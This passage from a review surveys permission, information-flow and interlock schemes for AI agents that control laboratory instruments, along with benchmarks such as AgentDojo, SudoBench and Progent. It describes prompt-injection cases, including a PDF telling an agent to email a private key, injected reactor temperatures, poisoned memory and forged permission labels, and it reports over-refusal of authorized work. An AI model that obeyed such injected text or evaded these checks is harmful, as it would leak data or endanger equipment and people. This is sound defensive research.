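Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the token has limits. An approver may sign without reading, so the protocol requires the request to show the actual values and hazards, not just the hash. A laboratory might also label a hazardous function S1 to save itself trouble, and its signature on the description would still be valid. To address this, they propose a shared list of minimum safety classes for each type of instrument.

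LAP is only a design. Nobody has implemented it, so it isn't clear how much trouble the tokens would cause in a working laboratory.

### Consent in a shared notebook

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, took a simpler approach. Their system, InstrMCP, connects agents to physics instruments through a notebook, a document that contains code, results and comments. The agent and the scientist both work in it. InstrMCP has three privilege modes, with admirably blunt names:

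- **Safe.** The agent can read instrument settings, data and the notebook, but can't change anything.
- **Unsafe.** The agent can also edit and run code in the notebook, but a dialog asks the scientist to approve each such action.
- **Dangerous.** The software approves everything automatically.

These modes are broad because the agent changes an instrument's settings by running code. The mode that lets it plot a curve also lets it ramp a magnet, and the scientist who reads the dialog is the only safeguard that distinguishes the two. A data analyst role would need finer permissions that allow plotting but not instrument changes.

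InstrMCP also scans code for dangerous commands in every mode. Cai and colleagues haven't tested the scanner against attackers and acknowledge that disguised code could evade it, as happened with the trapped-ion filter. They rely on containers and the operating system for stronger isolation.

InstrMCP also accepts new tools while it is running and keeps them after a restart. The new tools go through the same dialogs and scanner as the old ones, but over a few months a group could accumulate many tools that nobody has reviewed properly.

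To test how well agents use instruments, Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 37 tasks from real condensed-matter experiments. Virtual instruments returned the data recorded in those experiments, and ten combinations of model and agent software each tried every task five times. The agents met 70% to 83% of the grading criteria for measurement but only 28% to 46% of those for analysis. About 1.5% of the missed criteria were due to errors in operating the instruments, and 36% were due to errors in quantitative analysis.

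Agents with early 2026 models could therefore operate these virtual instruments fairly well. But the 1.5% doesn't measure how often they gave dangerous commands, because a virtual magnet can't overheat and the simulations mostly left out drift and hysteresis (an instrument's response depending on its earlier settings). An agent could have received full marks for a measurement that would have ruined a real sample.

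The benchmark also ran entirely in dangerous mode, so it provides no data on how scientists would handle consent dialogs, such as how long they would spend on them or whether they would read them.

The analysis errors affect safety as well as science, because an agent chooses its next measurement based on its interpretation of the last one. A bad fit can lead to a series of pointless measurements, all of which the agent's permissions allow. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues gave agents clean data and asked only for the analysis. The share of criteria met rose by 26 percentage points on average, which suggests that running the instruments and analysing the data in one long session makes the analysis worse. A group could give the analysis to a separate agent with no access to the instruments, which would also follow the principle of least privilege.

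### Shared instruments at synchrotrons

A synchrotron serves dozens of experiments at once, and many of its users stay for only a few days. Its staff need to give visitors enough access to do their work without letting either them or their agents disturb the rest of the facility.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026) draws on several agent systems at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory. It recommends treating an agent as a fallible operator and never as a safety controller. Each agent should have a list of permitted tools, scans and devices, with separate read and write permissions where practical.

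Their strongest suggestion is to put some of these rules in EPICS, the control system that many such facilities use. EPICS gives every motor position, temperature and detector setting a named variable. A dedicated gateway could show an agent only certain variables, each read-only unless the agent's workflow needs to change it. For example, an agent that aligns samples might be allowed to read the beam current and set the positions of two motors. Unlike a gateway for tool calls, this one would also cover scripts that the agent writes, provided they have no other route to the control system.

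Permissions alone don't prevent collisions between two authorized users. A scientist might move a sample forward while an agent is moving the detector towards it. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a common lock that every program must hold before it changes the instrument, including the programs that people use. The lock should expire safely if its holder crashes, and an operator should be able to take it back at any time.

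BAIT MCP, a tool server for instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, runs requests to read a device in the background but sends requests to change one to the single slot in which scans run. The control system therefore refuses the change if a scan is in progress. This protection covers only requests that go through that control software, so it won't stop someone from moving the same motor with another program.

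BAIT MCP deliberately has no approval step. Du and colleagues want approvals to take place in the agent's own software, where the operator can see them. But if that software has no approval step either, it will move hardware without review, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A token like LAP's would solve this, because the operator could approve the action in the agent's software and the tool server could still require proof of approval.

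Other systems at the facility show how roles can work in practice:

- **APEXA** divides 60 tools among five specialist agents, and a simple keyword program sends each request to one of them. The agent that controls motors has no tools for overwriting files. A user can presumably still reach all five specialists by asking for different things, so this protects better against a confused agent than against an unauthorized person.
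- **AutoPILOT**, which is still under development, can look up devices and draft commands for a scan. A person has to review each command before it runs.
- **Osprey**, which also runs at other accelerators, puts every tool call through checks on its scope, limits and authorization before it can reach the hardware.

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform in testing at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in Berkeley. The user's login determines which tools the agent gets. With a staff login, the agent has tools to change device settings and abort scans, which a visitor's agent doesn't have. Motor movements above a set distance require the operator's approval. A logbook records every tool call, its arguments and the person whose login authorized it, so staff can reconstruct a session.

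These permissions are less strict than they look. A scientist can connect an outside program, such as a coding agent on a laptop, by approving a single prompt. The program then receives the scientist's session tokens and can act with the scientist's authority until the session ends. Giving the program its own token, with fewer permissions, would be safer.

The agent can also write new control panels and load them into the running application. A person can refuse a panel, and the software checks that its code loads, but that code runs inside the control program. Permission to create panels may therefore let the agent do much more than create panels.

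In one session, a scientist asked for a control panel for moving samples between two chambers. The agent had to match the scientist's names for the motors to the names in the system. It flagged one doubtful match but assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning. The scientist noticed and corrected both. Otherwise, the panel could have moved the wrong part of the machine, and a permission check would have allowed it for any user with access to both devices.

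### Why interlocks must stay independent

An interlock is a device that physically prevents a dangerous action unless certain conditions are met. At a synchrotron, for example, the X-ray shutter won't open while somebody can still enter the experimental enclosure. Pandolfi and colleagues state that the agent and its tools are not part of the safety system for equipment or people. Device controllers and separate hardware provide that protection, and they reject unsafe commands from both people and agents.

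This separation matters because software layers can all fail together. Suppose the temperature probe slips out of the chemistry group's reactor while the agent is heating a flask to 60 °C, and the probe reads 25 °C. The agent, the gateway and the reactor's controller all rely on that reading, so the heater stays on. A cutoff with its own sensor on the heating plate would still turn off the power.

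To be independent, the cutoff also needs its own way to interrupt the power, and the agent must not be able to reset it or change its threshold. A temperature limit in the reactor's settings doesn't qualify if the agent's account can edit those settings. The cutoff should not depend on a network connection or on the computer that runs the agent.

LAP requires an instrument to report on its own interlocks before a hazardous operation, but treats the report as advisory because faulty or compromised software could send a false one. Zhu and colleagues call physical interlocks "the last line of defense".

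The emergency stop in the Toronto agent's interface blocks new submissions but lets the current injection finish, which is reasonable for LC-MS. A robot arm needs a button that cuts its power, because it could hit someone if it were allowed to finish its current movement.

Consent dialogs don't replace interlocks, since a tired scientist can approve a harmful command. Cai and colleagues left out high-risk operations, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat, and said these would need interlocks as well as dialogs.

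Interlocks are crude, however. A thermal cutoff responds only to temperature, whether the flask contains water or an unstable peroxide, and it may ruin the experiment when it trips. The agent's limit should therefore be stricter than the interlock's, so that the software refuses a bad request before the hardware has to intervene. In the chemistry group, the agent can heat the reactor to 80 °C at most, and the cutoff should be set far enough above that to allow normal operation. Neither limit makes the reaction itself safe, so a chemist still has to approve what goes into the flask.

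### What single deployments can show

Deploying controls on real equipment can show that they work well enough for people to get something done. It also exposes problems that a designer may not have anticipated, such as the lack of a way to amend a campaign in the Toronto deployment.

It is much harder to learn how safe the controls are. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 automated research workflows, proposes counting actions, valid experiments, campaigns and confirmed claims separately. By those measures, the Toronto study has 465 tool calls and usable data from 26 wells, but only one campaign. Its main chemical finding, that potassium permanganate gave the most product, was the same when the researchers integrated the peaks with separate software, but they tested each condition in only one well, so the finding still needs to be repeated.

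One campaign without an accident is very weak evidence about the risk of accidents. Even if 95% of campaigns ended in an accident, one in 20 would not. If campaigns are independent, it would take about 300 in a row without an accident to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1% per campaign. Nobody has published a series like that for an agent running instruments, and groups may be less likely to publish campaigns that damaged their equipment.

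The Toronto campaign also had no attacker and no comparison without the checks, and nobody pressed the emergency stop. The trapped-ion study provides better evidence about its controls because the researchers tried hard to defeat them. Other laboratories could attempt this with a simulator or with the dangerous parts disconnected, and test the emergency stop during a harmless run.

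## Permitted calls that combine into a forbidden result

Apart from budgets, nearly all the rules described so far apply to one tool call at a time, so an agent can follow them all and still do something its group would not have approved.

Suppose the chemistry group adds an eleventh tool, which posts short updates to the group's public web page. The group expects mistakes there to do little harm, so it puts the tool at level 1 and adds it to the computational chemist's role. On Friday a chemist asks the agent for an update on the solvents project:

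1. The agent reads the project's unpublished results. Its role includes the tool, its clearance of 2 is high enough and the chemist belongs to the project, so the enforcement point allows the call.
2. The agent posts a three-sentence summary. Its role includes this tool too, and its clearance is more than high enough, so the enforcement point allows the call.

The summary gives the boiling point of a solvent that the group was about to patent. Nobody attacked the agent, and every check worked as designed. Microsoft describes the same gap in office software, where a credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Traditional access control checks whether a credential may be used for a resource, but not what the agent has already read.

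The group could remove the posting tool, but it would lose the harmless updates too. The toxicologist's role had the same problem from the start, because it combines access to unpublished results with literature search. A query to an outside search service can contain the name of an unpublished compound.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control deals with this by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label over to whatever the agent makes from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. One part is secrecy (public or secret), and the other is trust (trusted or untrusted). When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive value of each part:

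(*s*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), max(*t*₁, *t*₂))

Here secret ranks above public, and untrusted ranks above trusted. Combined data takes the higher-ranked label of each kind, so combining a public, untrusted web page with secret, trusted results produces data that is secret and untrusted.

The label builds up as the agent works:

1. The agent's context starts out public and trusted, because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request.
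2. When a tool returns a result, software outside the model labels it according to where it came from.
3. If the result enters the context, the context's label becomes the combination of the two.
4. Whatever the model writes next, including a tool call, gets the context's label. This is cautious, because the model may have ignored the secret part.
5. Before the call runs, the enforcement point compares its label with the rule for that tool.

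Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The first requires a trusted label for any consequential action, such as a bank transfer, which stops prompt injections from triggering these actions. The second requires any call that sends information out to have a label that permits every recipient to read that information. This limits what an injection can leak but doesn't stop the injection itself.

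The chemistry group needs only the secrecy part for its web page, with the rule that posts must be public:

| Call | Label before | Decision | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up ethanol in the compound database | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Post "This week's calculations have finished" | Public | Allowed | Public |
| Read the unpublished results | Public | Allowed | Secret |
| Post a summary of the solvents project | Secret | Refused | Secret |

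The agent calls the posting tool twice, and only the call it makes after reading the results fails. Bell and LaPadula's \*-property, another rule based on ordered clearances, would have prevented the agent from having access to both the results and the posting tool at once.

Costa and colleagues also let a secrecy label be more detailed than two levels by listing the people who may read the data. Combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

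When a tool reads and sends data in a single call, the monitor has to add the label of the data the tool is about to read before deciding whether to allow the call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A monitor that checks only the label before the call allows it, because no secret data has been read yet.

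### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues built these ideas into an agent system called FIDES. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly into a public output. The guarantee doesn't cover timing leaks or what an observer can work out from the agent's choices. For example, an outside service's operator who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to guess something about the results that led to those calls. Blocking every indirect leak would mean banning nearly all public actions after the agent reads any secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

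FIDES can also keep the context's label low by storing restricted data that a tool returns in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. In the chemistry group, an agent could send unpublished structures to the quantum chemistry code this way and then post an unrelated update. It still couldn't post the variable, because the label stays with the data.

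If the agent needs to know something about the hidden data, it can use a separate model without tools to read the variable and return a short answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a group might reasonably let the agent act on that answer even when the source is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without enforcement, 152 prompt injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules enforced, none succeeded against either.

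The labels in this test were unusually accurate because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A laboratory has no list of the fields attackers will use. The attacks are also dated. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because frontier models now resist its injections without any defence.

The rules cost a lot of usefulness, even with no attacks:

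| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% completed | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% completed | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% completed | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% completed | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every domain except travel, where most tools could run on untrusted data and GPT-4o used the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

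Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules intentionally blocked the transaction because the file was untrusted. Chemists often want an agent to do something very similar, such as heat a flask according to a procedure in a downloaded paper. A strict trust rule would block that call every time.

### Why labels become too restrictive

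Combining labels can leave the context's label unchanged or make it stricter, but never looser. Security researchers call the resulting buildup of restrictions label creep. An agent that reads one outside paper in the morning is still working in an untrusted context that afternoon. If it has also read unpublished results, it can neither post an update nor run the reactor.

Kravchenko and colleagues proved that once a label is too strict for a call, nothing else the agent reads can loosen it. They also showed that the label can tighten at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times, where |*U*| is the number of possible readers and |*T*| is the number of trust levels. For five people and two trust levels, the maximum is six steps, after which nobody is allowed to read anything the agent writes.

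Some of this strictness is unnecessary, because a model doesn't use everything in its context. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sightline* that 12% to 14% of the inputs to language model calls in open-source programs never affected the output. Their tool uses the model's internal attention to estimate which inputs the output used. When they set it to miss about 1% of the real uses, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels.

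That is a useful improvement, but it makes the guarantee statistical. The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has an incentive to write something that doesn't resemble them. The figures also suggest that most label creep in single calls is justified, since at least 86% of the inputs affected the output.

Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, so that secret data read by one agent doesn't affect the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, without using a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that involved a secret label. Using more agents reduced this share, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. Direct links between agents also helped, because a coordinator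 that relays all the agents' messages picks up all their labels. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and many calls still involved a secret label even with an ideal layout.

The rest has to come from declassification, or deliberately releasing a particular piece of secret information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) pairs it with endorsement, or accepting a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. In the chemistry group, the project leader could read the Friday summary, delete the boiling point and approve the rest. An agent can also plan its steps so that it needs fewer of these approvals.

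APPA, the system built by Kravchenko and colleagues, offers several ways to recover from a refusal. A person or an approved program can authorize one exact call without changing the label. A trusted program can produce a cleaned copy of the data, such as one with names removed. The agent can also open a temporary branch, read the untrusted material there, return a value in a fixed format and discard everything else.

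For example, a branch could read a downloaded procedure and return only a temperature between 20 and 80 °C. That number can't carry an injected instruction. The procedure's author could still make the branch return 80 when the safe value is 40, so the group has to decide whether to trust the number.

In tests with three recent models, no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes under APPA, and the agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks. On simulated company workflows, one model completed 88% of its tasks with the full system and 56.5% without the temporary branches. Kravchenko and colleagues designed these workflows and wrote the policies for them, so a laboratory with less carefully prepared rules should expect worse results.

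### Judging the whole sequence

Labels can't detect information that becomes sensitive only when combined. If an agent combines ten facts labeled public, the result is also labeled public, however revealing it is.

Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, have a language model look at the whole sequence instead. Their system adds checks to an existing research agent that develops an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. It keeps a running record of risks, so that a warning about the idea is still visible when the agent chooses its tools. Before each tool call, a verifier examines the proposed call together with all the earlier ones and gives three judgements:

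- *h* is 1 if the research request is harmful, and 0 otherwise.
- *c* is 1 if the calls together form a dangerous sequence, and 0 otherwise.
- *r* is 0 if the call is safe on its own, 0.1 if this is uncertain and 0.2 if it is unsafe.

The score is

*s* = 0.4*h* + 0.4*c* + *r*

The verifier blocks a call if *s* is above 0.5, suggests a safer alternative if *s* is from 0.4 to 0.5, and allows the call if *s* is lower. If each call looks safe but the sequence is dangerous, *s* is 0.4, so the verifier suggests an alternative instead of blocking the call. If a call is unsafe on its own but isn't part of a harmful request or dangerous sequence, *s* is only 0.2 and the verifier allows it. SciTrace therefore needs to be used alongside ordinary permissions.

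Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on SciSafetyBench, which has 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks about risky tool use in six scientific fields. Compared with the original agent's own safety checks, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points across four models. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 81.2% to 94.7%.

SciTrace intervened in 63 (78.8%) of the 80 tasks in which the original monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. It did worst in information science, where it intervened in nine of 14. In one of the cases it missed, an agent auditing access to data looked up an institution's staff directory, matched the names to publications and then retrieved salary bands. Together, the three calls built a sensitive profile of each employee, but the verifier gave the sequence a score of 0.

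If the salary bands had been labeled secret, the profile would have been secret too, and the agent could still have compiled it but not published it.

SciTrace uses the same model to run the agent and to check it, so the check may miss a danger that the model missed while planning. The evaluation used GPT-4o to judge which sequences were unsafe. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its judgements correlated less well with people's in physics and materials science (about 0.62) than in biology and chemistry (about 0.81). All the benchmark's tasks were high-risk, so it doesn't measure how often SciTrace would interfere with ordinary research. The checks also made each run 37% to 44% slower, whereas a gateway usually adds milliseconds to a call.

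False alarms could be a serious problem in science, because some researchers, such as toxicologists, routinely use sensitive tools for harmless work. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to judge an agent's steps in context. The model wrongly flagged 307 harmless examples, and 43.6% of these were uses of sensitive tools.

### Rules about earlier calls

An administrator who knows which combinations are dangerous can write rules about them. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribute-based system whose rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and the session's history. The chemistry group could refuse any post in a session that has already read unpublished results. It could also block the reactor in any session that has used the synthesis-route program, even if the agent had access to both tools. For cases that are harder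 to define, AgentGuard can consult a language model or a person.

A rule about call history is simpler than a label but less reliable at tracking data. Suppose an agent copies unpublished results into a notebook on Monday, and another session reads the notebook on Tuesday. Tuesday's history contains no call to the results database, so the rule doesn't apply. A label stored with the notebook entry would still be there. Luo and colleagues report no measurements and list protection for multi-agent systems as future work.

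If the labels are correct and every call passes through the check, no text can make the enforcement point publish a secret result. But someone has to label the result as secret first. A model can object to a combination of calls that nobody anticipated, but it may miss the same combination another time, or an attacker may persuade it to allow the calls. It makes sense to use both labels and a model, provided that the model can only add refusals, not override them.

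### When an agent can do without the restricted tool

All of these checks assume that the agent has to call the tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises the concern that capable agents may increasingly be able to approximate part of what some restricted biological tools do, using published papers, documentation and open software. The brief warns that this could weaken schemes that rely mainly on restricting individual tools or datasets.

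If an agent builds a substitute, the server that hosts the original tool receives no request to refuse. Withholding the "submit job" tool similarly made no difference, because the agent could write a script. Substitutes are harder to prevent, though, because no single institution controls the public material.

The brief is preliminary and doesn't measure how close such substitutes come to the originals. A poor approximation might be useless, so restricting a tool can still slow a malicious user down and worsen their results. But the restriction shouldn't be an institution's only safeguard. The Forum recommends additional authorization, logging and human review for higher-risk work, and monitoring that covers code and data access as well as tool calls. It also supports screening orders for synthetic DNA. A screening company can examine an order whichever software produced the design, so this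 check still works if someone has bypassed the restricted tool.

### Does science need deterministic enforcement?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make the strongest case for relying on fixed rules. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and they argue that no amount of training can make an agent secure enough for high-stakes science. Their proposed Trinity Defense Architecture has three parts:

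- A gate accepts only actions from a finite list and checks each one against fixed rules, without using a language model.
- Labels control where information can go.
- A planner reads outside material but can't run privileged tools, while a separate worker runs approved actions but doesn't read raw outside material.

In their example, a PDF contains hidden text that tells the agent to email a private key to an attacker. The planner may follow this instruction and propose the email, but the gate blocks the email because the key is confidential and nobody has declassified it.

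Bhattarai and Vu make three claims. One is that training alone can't guarantee that a model will separate commands from data, because the model receives both as one stream of text and an attacker can imitate any feature that marks a command. Their theorem is that some text will fool the model with a probability above zero. This is almost automatically true because a language model normally gives every possible output some probability. The theorem doesn't distinguish a probability of one in a hundred from one in a trillion, a difference that would matter a great deal in practice. Still, an attacker can search for the text that works best. The argument also applies to models used as checkers, like SciTrace's, if they read text from outsiders.

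Their second claim is that secure authorization requires deterministic enforcement, because "probabilistic compliance is not security". This follows if security means a guarantee. But laboratories routinely accept small risks, and a group might reasonably accept a small chance of failure when an agent searches the literature but not when it controls a reactor. The claim is most convincing where a single failure would be disastrous or irreversible.

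The third claim is that Trinity is sufficient to prevent forbidden actions and information flows. The theorem about the gate assumes that the gate works correctly and that every action passes through it, so the conclusion is hardly surprising. The theorem takes as given the difficult work of writing the rules, labelling the data and closing the other routes. Bhattarai and Vu say explicitly that Trinity doesn't prevent harm from authorized actions.

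The finite list of actions also excludes unrestricted code, unless a group lists "run this script in the sandbox" as one action and relies on the sandbox for security.

Bhattarai and Vu's example labels are also flawed because they form a single order, from untrusted to internal to confidential. If an agent combines an untrusted paper with confidential results, the combination is labeled only as confidential, and the label no longer shows that the paper was untrusted. The two-part labels of Costa and colleagues would record both facts. One of the example rules also checks only the most recent input, so it would no longer apply if an agent read a malicious paper and then a harmless internal file.

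Nobody has yet reported measurements of Trinity, but Bhattarai and Vu propose targets, including no forbidden calls, fewer than 5% false refusals and less than a 10% loss in completed tasks. FIDES missed the task-completion target by a wide margin with GPT-4o. APPA's task completion on its simulated company workflows was within a few percentage points of that of comparable agents with permissive settings, so the target may be realistic when the policies fit the work closely.

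Bhattarai and Vu also argue that science needs this architecture because readers must be able to trace a claim to its sources. Labels and logs help with that, but a label can't show that a statement came from the model's training or that the model made it up. Privilege separation also can't keep outside papers from influencing a conclusion, which they are supposed to do in a literature review.

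## Measuring how much protection permissions give

Bhattarai and Vu's targets include zero forbidden calls, but a group can check this only after deciding which calls are forbidden. It then has to measure how often those calls run, how often they would have run without the permissions, and how much ordinary work the agent still finishes. Most controlled measurements come from simulated office, banking and shopping tasks.

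### What counts as a violation

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, defines a violation as a call *c* that runs without permission:

violation(*c*) = executed(*c*) and not permitted(*c*)

Whether a call is permitted depends on the user's request and the legitimate steps before it. An agent doesn't commit a violation by reading a malicious instruction or by proposing a call that the enforcement point refuses.

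The paper counts an attack as successful only if it changes or discloses something outside the agent, so reading data alone doesn't count. This criterion is too lenient for the chemistry group, because a student's agent does harm as soon as it reads the catalyst project's results.

The group should write its scoring rule before running any tests, because a researcher who picks a rule after seeing the data can easily end up with the most convenient one. Leong calculated failure rates from 1.21% to 20.2% for the same set of trials, depending on the rule. The lowest rate came from the rule fixed in advance, which counted only deletions whose target contained the protected folder's path. A second rule also counted deletions of a parent folder and gave 12.9%. The second rule seems better, since deleting a parent folder deletes everything inside it, but Leong chose it after seeing the data.

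Counting refusals is a poor way to measure violations because refusals can have other causes. In the Toronto chromatography log, only one of the 12 refusals was for lack of authority.

### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized invocation rate | tasks in which the agent selects a forbidden tool ÷ all tasks |
| Attack success rate | attacks that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attacks |
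| False acceptance rate | forbidden calls that the enforcement point allows ÷ forbidden calls it receives |
| False denial rate | needed calls that it refuses ÷ needed calls it receives |
| Task success | tasks completed with no attack ÷ tasks run with no attack |
| Task success under attack | tasks completed despite an attack ÷ tasks run with an attack |
| Joint pass rate | pairs in which the agent handles both requests correctly ÷ all pairs |

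The unauthorized invocation rate mostly reflects the model's behavior, while the false acceptance rate measures how often the enforcement point allows forbidden calls. If the model never attempts a forbidden call, the false acceptance rate is undefined (zero divided by zero) and the experiment does not test enforcement. A report should therefore include the number of forbidden calls attempted.

An attack success rate means little without a task success rate, because an agent with no tools would resist every attack. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a joint pass rate, measured on 135 pairs of office requests. The requests in each pair are identical except for one fact about authority, such as whether a verified colleague or an outsider wrote a memo. To pass, the agent has to carry out one request and decline the other, so an agent that always refuses or always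 obeys scores zero.

Ten frontier models passed 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about authority. The rate rose to 49.3% when the software labelled the source of each document and listed the permissions that applied. With this information, four of the models, including GPT-5.4, declined at least 98% of the unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but declined only 32% of unauthorized ones, and passed 17% of pairs.

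Siu and colleagues also calculated that the joint pass rate would rise only to 62.9% if software blocked every unauthorized call, because blocking a bad call doesn't make the model carry out a good one.

### Baselines and attacks

Every result needs an undefended baseline with the same model, tasks, attacks and limit on turns. Without one, a low attack success rate might only show that the attacks were weak. The protection that the permissions add is

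1 − (attack success with permissions ÷ attack success without them)

The baseline also needs runs with no attack. Without them, the group can't tell whether the permissions blocked a task or the model would have failed at it anyway.

No single kind of attack tests the whole scheme. A reasonable set for a laboratory would include:

- an injected instruction to use a tool that the task doesn't need
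- an injected instruction to use the right tool with a different argument
- a malicious tool description
- a false entry in the agent's memory
- a user who claims a role they don't have
- an ordinary tool that fails, to see whether the agent turns to a more powerful one
- a document that imitates the system's own permission labels

Siu and colleagues tested ten models on documents containing false labels and permissions, and the models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 acted on 9 of 15 false grants of permission.

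### AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from two benchmarks, both described in *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). One of them, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks and 27 attack tasks. Combining these within each of its four simulated settings gives 629 cases in total. After each run, a program checks the final state of the simulated environment to decide whether the user's task and the attack succeeded.

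Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten agent scenarios and covers more types of attack. In its memory-poisoning tests, for example, the attacker plants an instruction in shared memory, and the agent later retrieves it as if it were past experience.

A permission scheme that doesn't check tool arguments can score well on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues sorted the benchmark's attack cases and found that 524 need a tool that the user's task doesn't, while 85 use the same tools with different arguments. The other 20 contain no comparable tool call. Blocking unneeded tools could therefore stop 86% of the 609 attacks they could classify, even if all 85 attacks that use the same tools succeeded.

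AgentDojo's tasks also differ greatly from scientific work. The dangerous argument in these tasks is often a recipient or an account number, and the user's request or a named file usually determines the correct value. In a laboratory, a reactor temperature that is safe for one mixture may be dangerous for another. Neither benchmark includes real instruments or supercomputer jobs that run overnight. Their results probably transfer best to a laboratory's messages, notebooks and database queries, and worst to code and equipment.

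### Progent's rules and results

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a permission system whose rules cover both tools and arguments. In the May 2026 version, each rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for when the system blocks the call. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message. In Progent's notation, with the fallbacks left out, the chemistry group's reactor operator might have these rules:

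```
allow  compound_database when { true }
allow  heated_reactor    when { temperature <= 80 and volume <= 50 }
forbid heated_reactor    when { solvent in ["diethyl ether", "pentane"] }
```

Progent checks a call as follows:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first.
2. It applies the first rule whose conditions are true.
3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The agent can heat 40 ml of water to 60 °C. It can't heat diethyl ether to 60 °C, because the forbid rule comes first, and it can't heat water to 95 °C, because no rule allows it. Conditions can also check the length of a list or match a pattern in text, but they refer only to the current call's arguments, so a daily computing limit would need a separate mechanism.

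Writing such rules for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

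*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent requires approval for any change to its rules that would allow a new call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had earlier warned that malicious tool results could lead Progent to relax its rules, and the approval requirement addresses part of that criticism. The paper's other criticism, that Progent's guarantees depend on how good its policies are, still applies.

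An organization can add a fixed policy that Progent checks before the task's policy. In the algorithm Shi and colleagues published, a call that the fixed policy doesn't mention passes to the task's policy, which can allow it. This contradicts their statement that the two policies together can never allow more than the fixed one. A laboratory that wants a role to act as an upper limit therefore has to explicitly forbid every tool outside that role.

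With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks and 70.3% of ASB attacks succeeded. Progent cut those rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and task success stayed about the same. In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The tests therefore mainly measured the policies that a language model wrote, and barely tested the solver's guarantee. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so review wouldn't be much of a burden if laboratory tasks were similar.

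Progent's results also show why the baseline matters. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of only 6.8% on AgentDojo, and Progent reduced it to 0.5%. This 93% reduction is close to the 97% for GPT-4o, but Progent prevented far fewer attacks per hundred attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.

### ToolFence and the gap that arguments leave

A limit on an argument doesn't stop an attack that uses a value within the limit. Suppose a chemist asks the reactor operator to follow an approved notebook entry, which specifies 60 °C, but a downloaded paper contains an instruction for the agent to use 75 °C. The 80 °C maximum allows both temperatures.

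ToolFence deals with this by recording where each sensitive argument must come from. It works in these steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, but no outside material. It writes permissions that specify the tool, the source of each sensitive argument and how many times the agent may make the call.
2. Before each call, ordinary software checks the tool, the argument values, the stage of the task and the remaining uses.
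3. If the task needs a permission that the first step missed, a separate model can grant it, and the software then checks the call again.

In the reactor example, the temperature would have to match the notebook entry, so ToolFence would refuse 75 °C.

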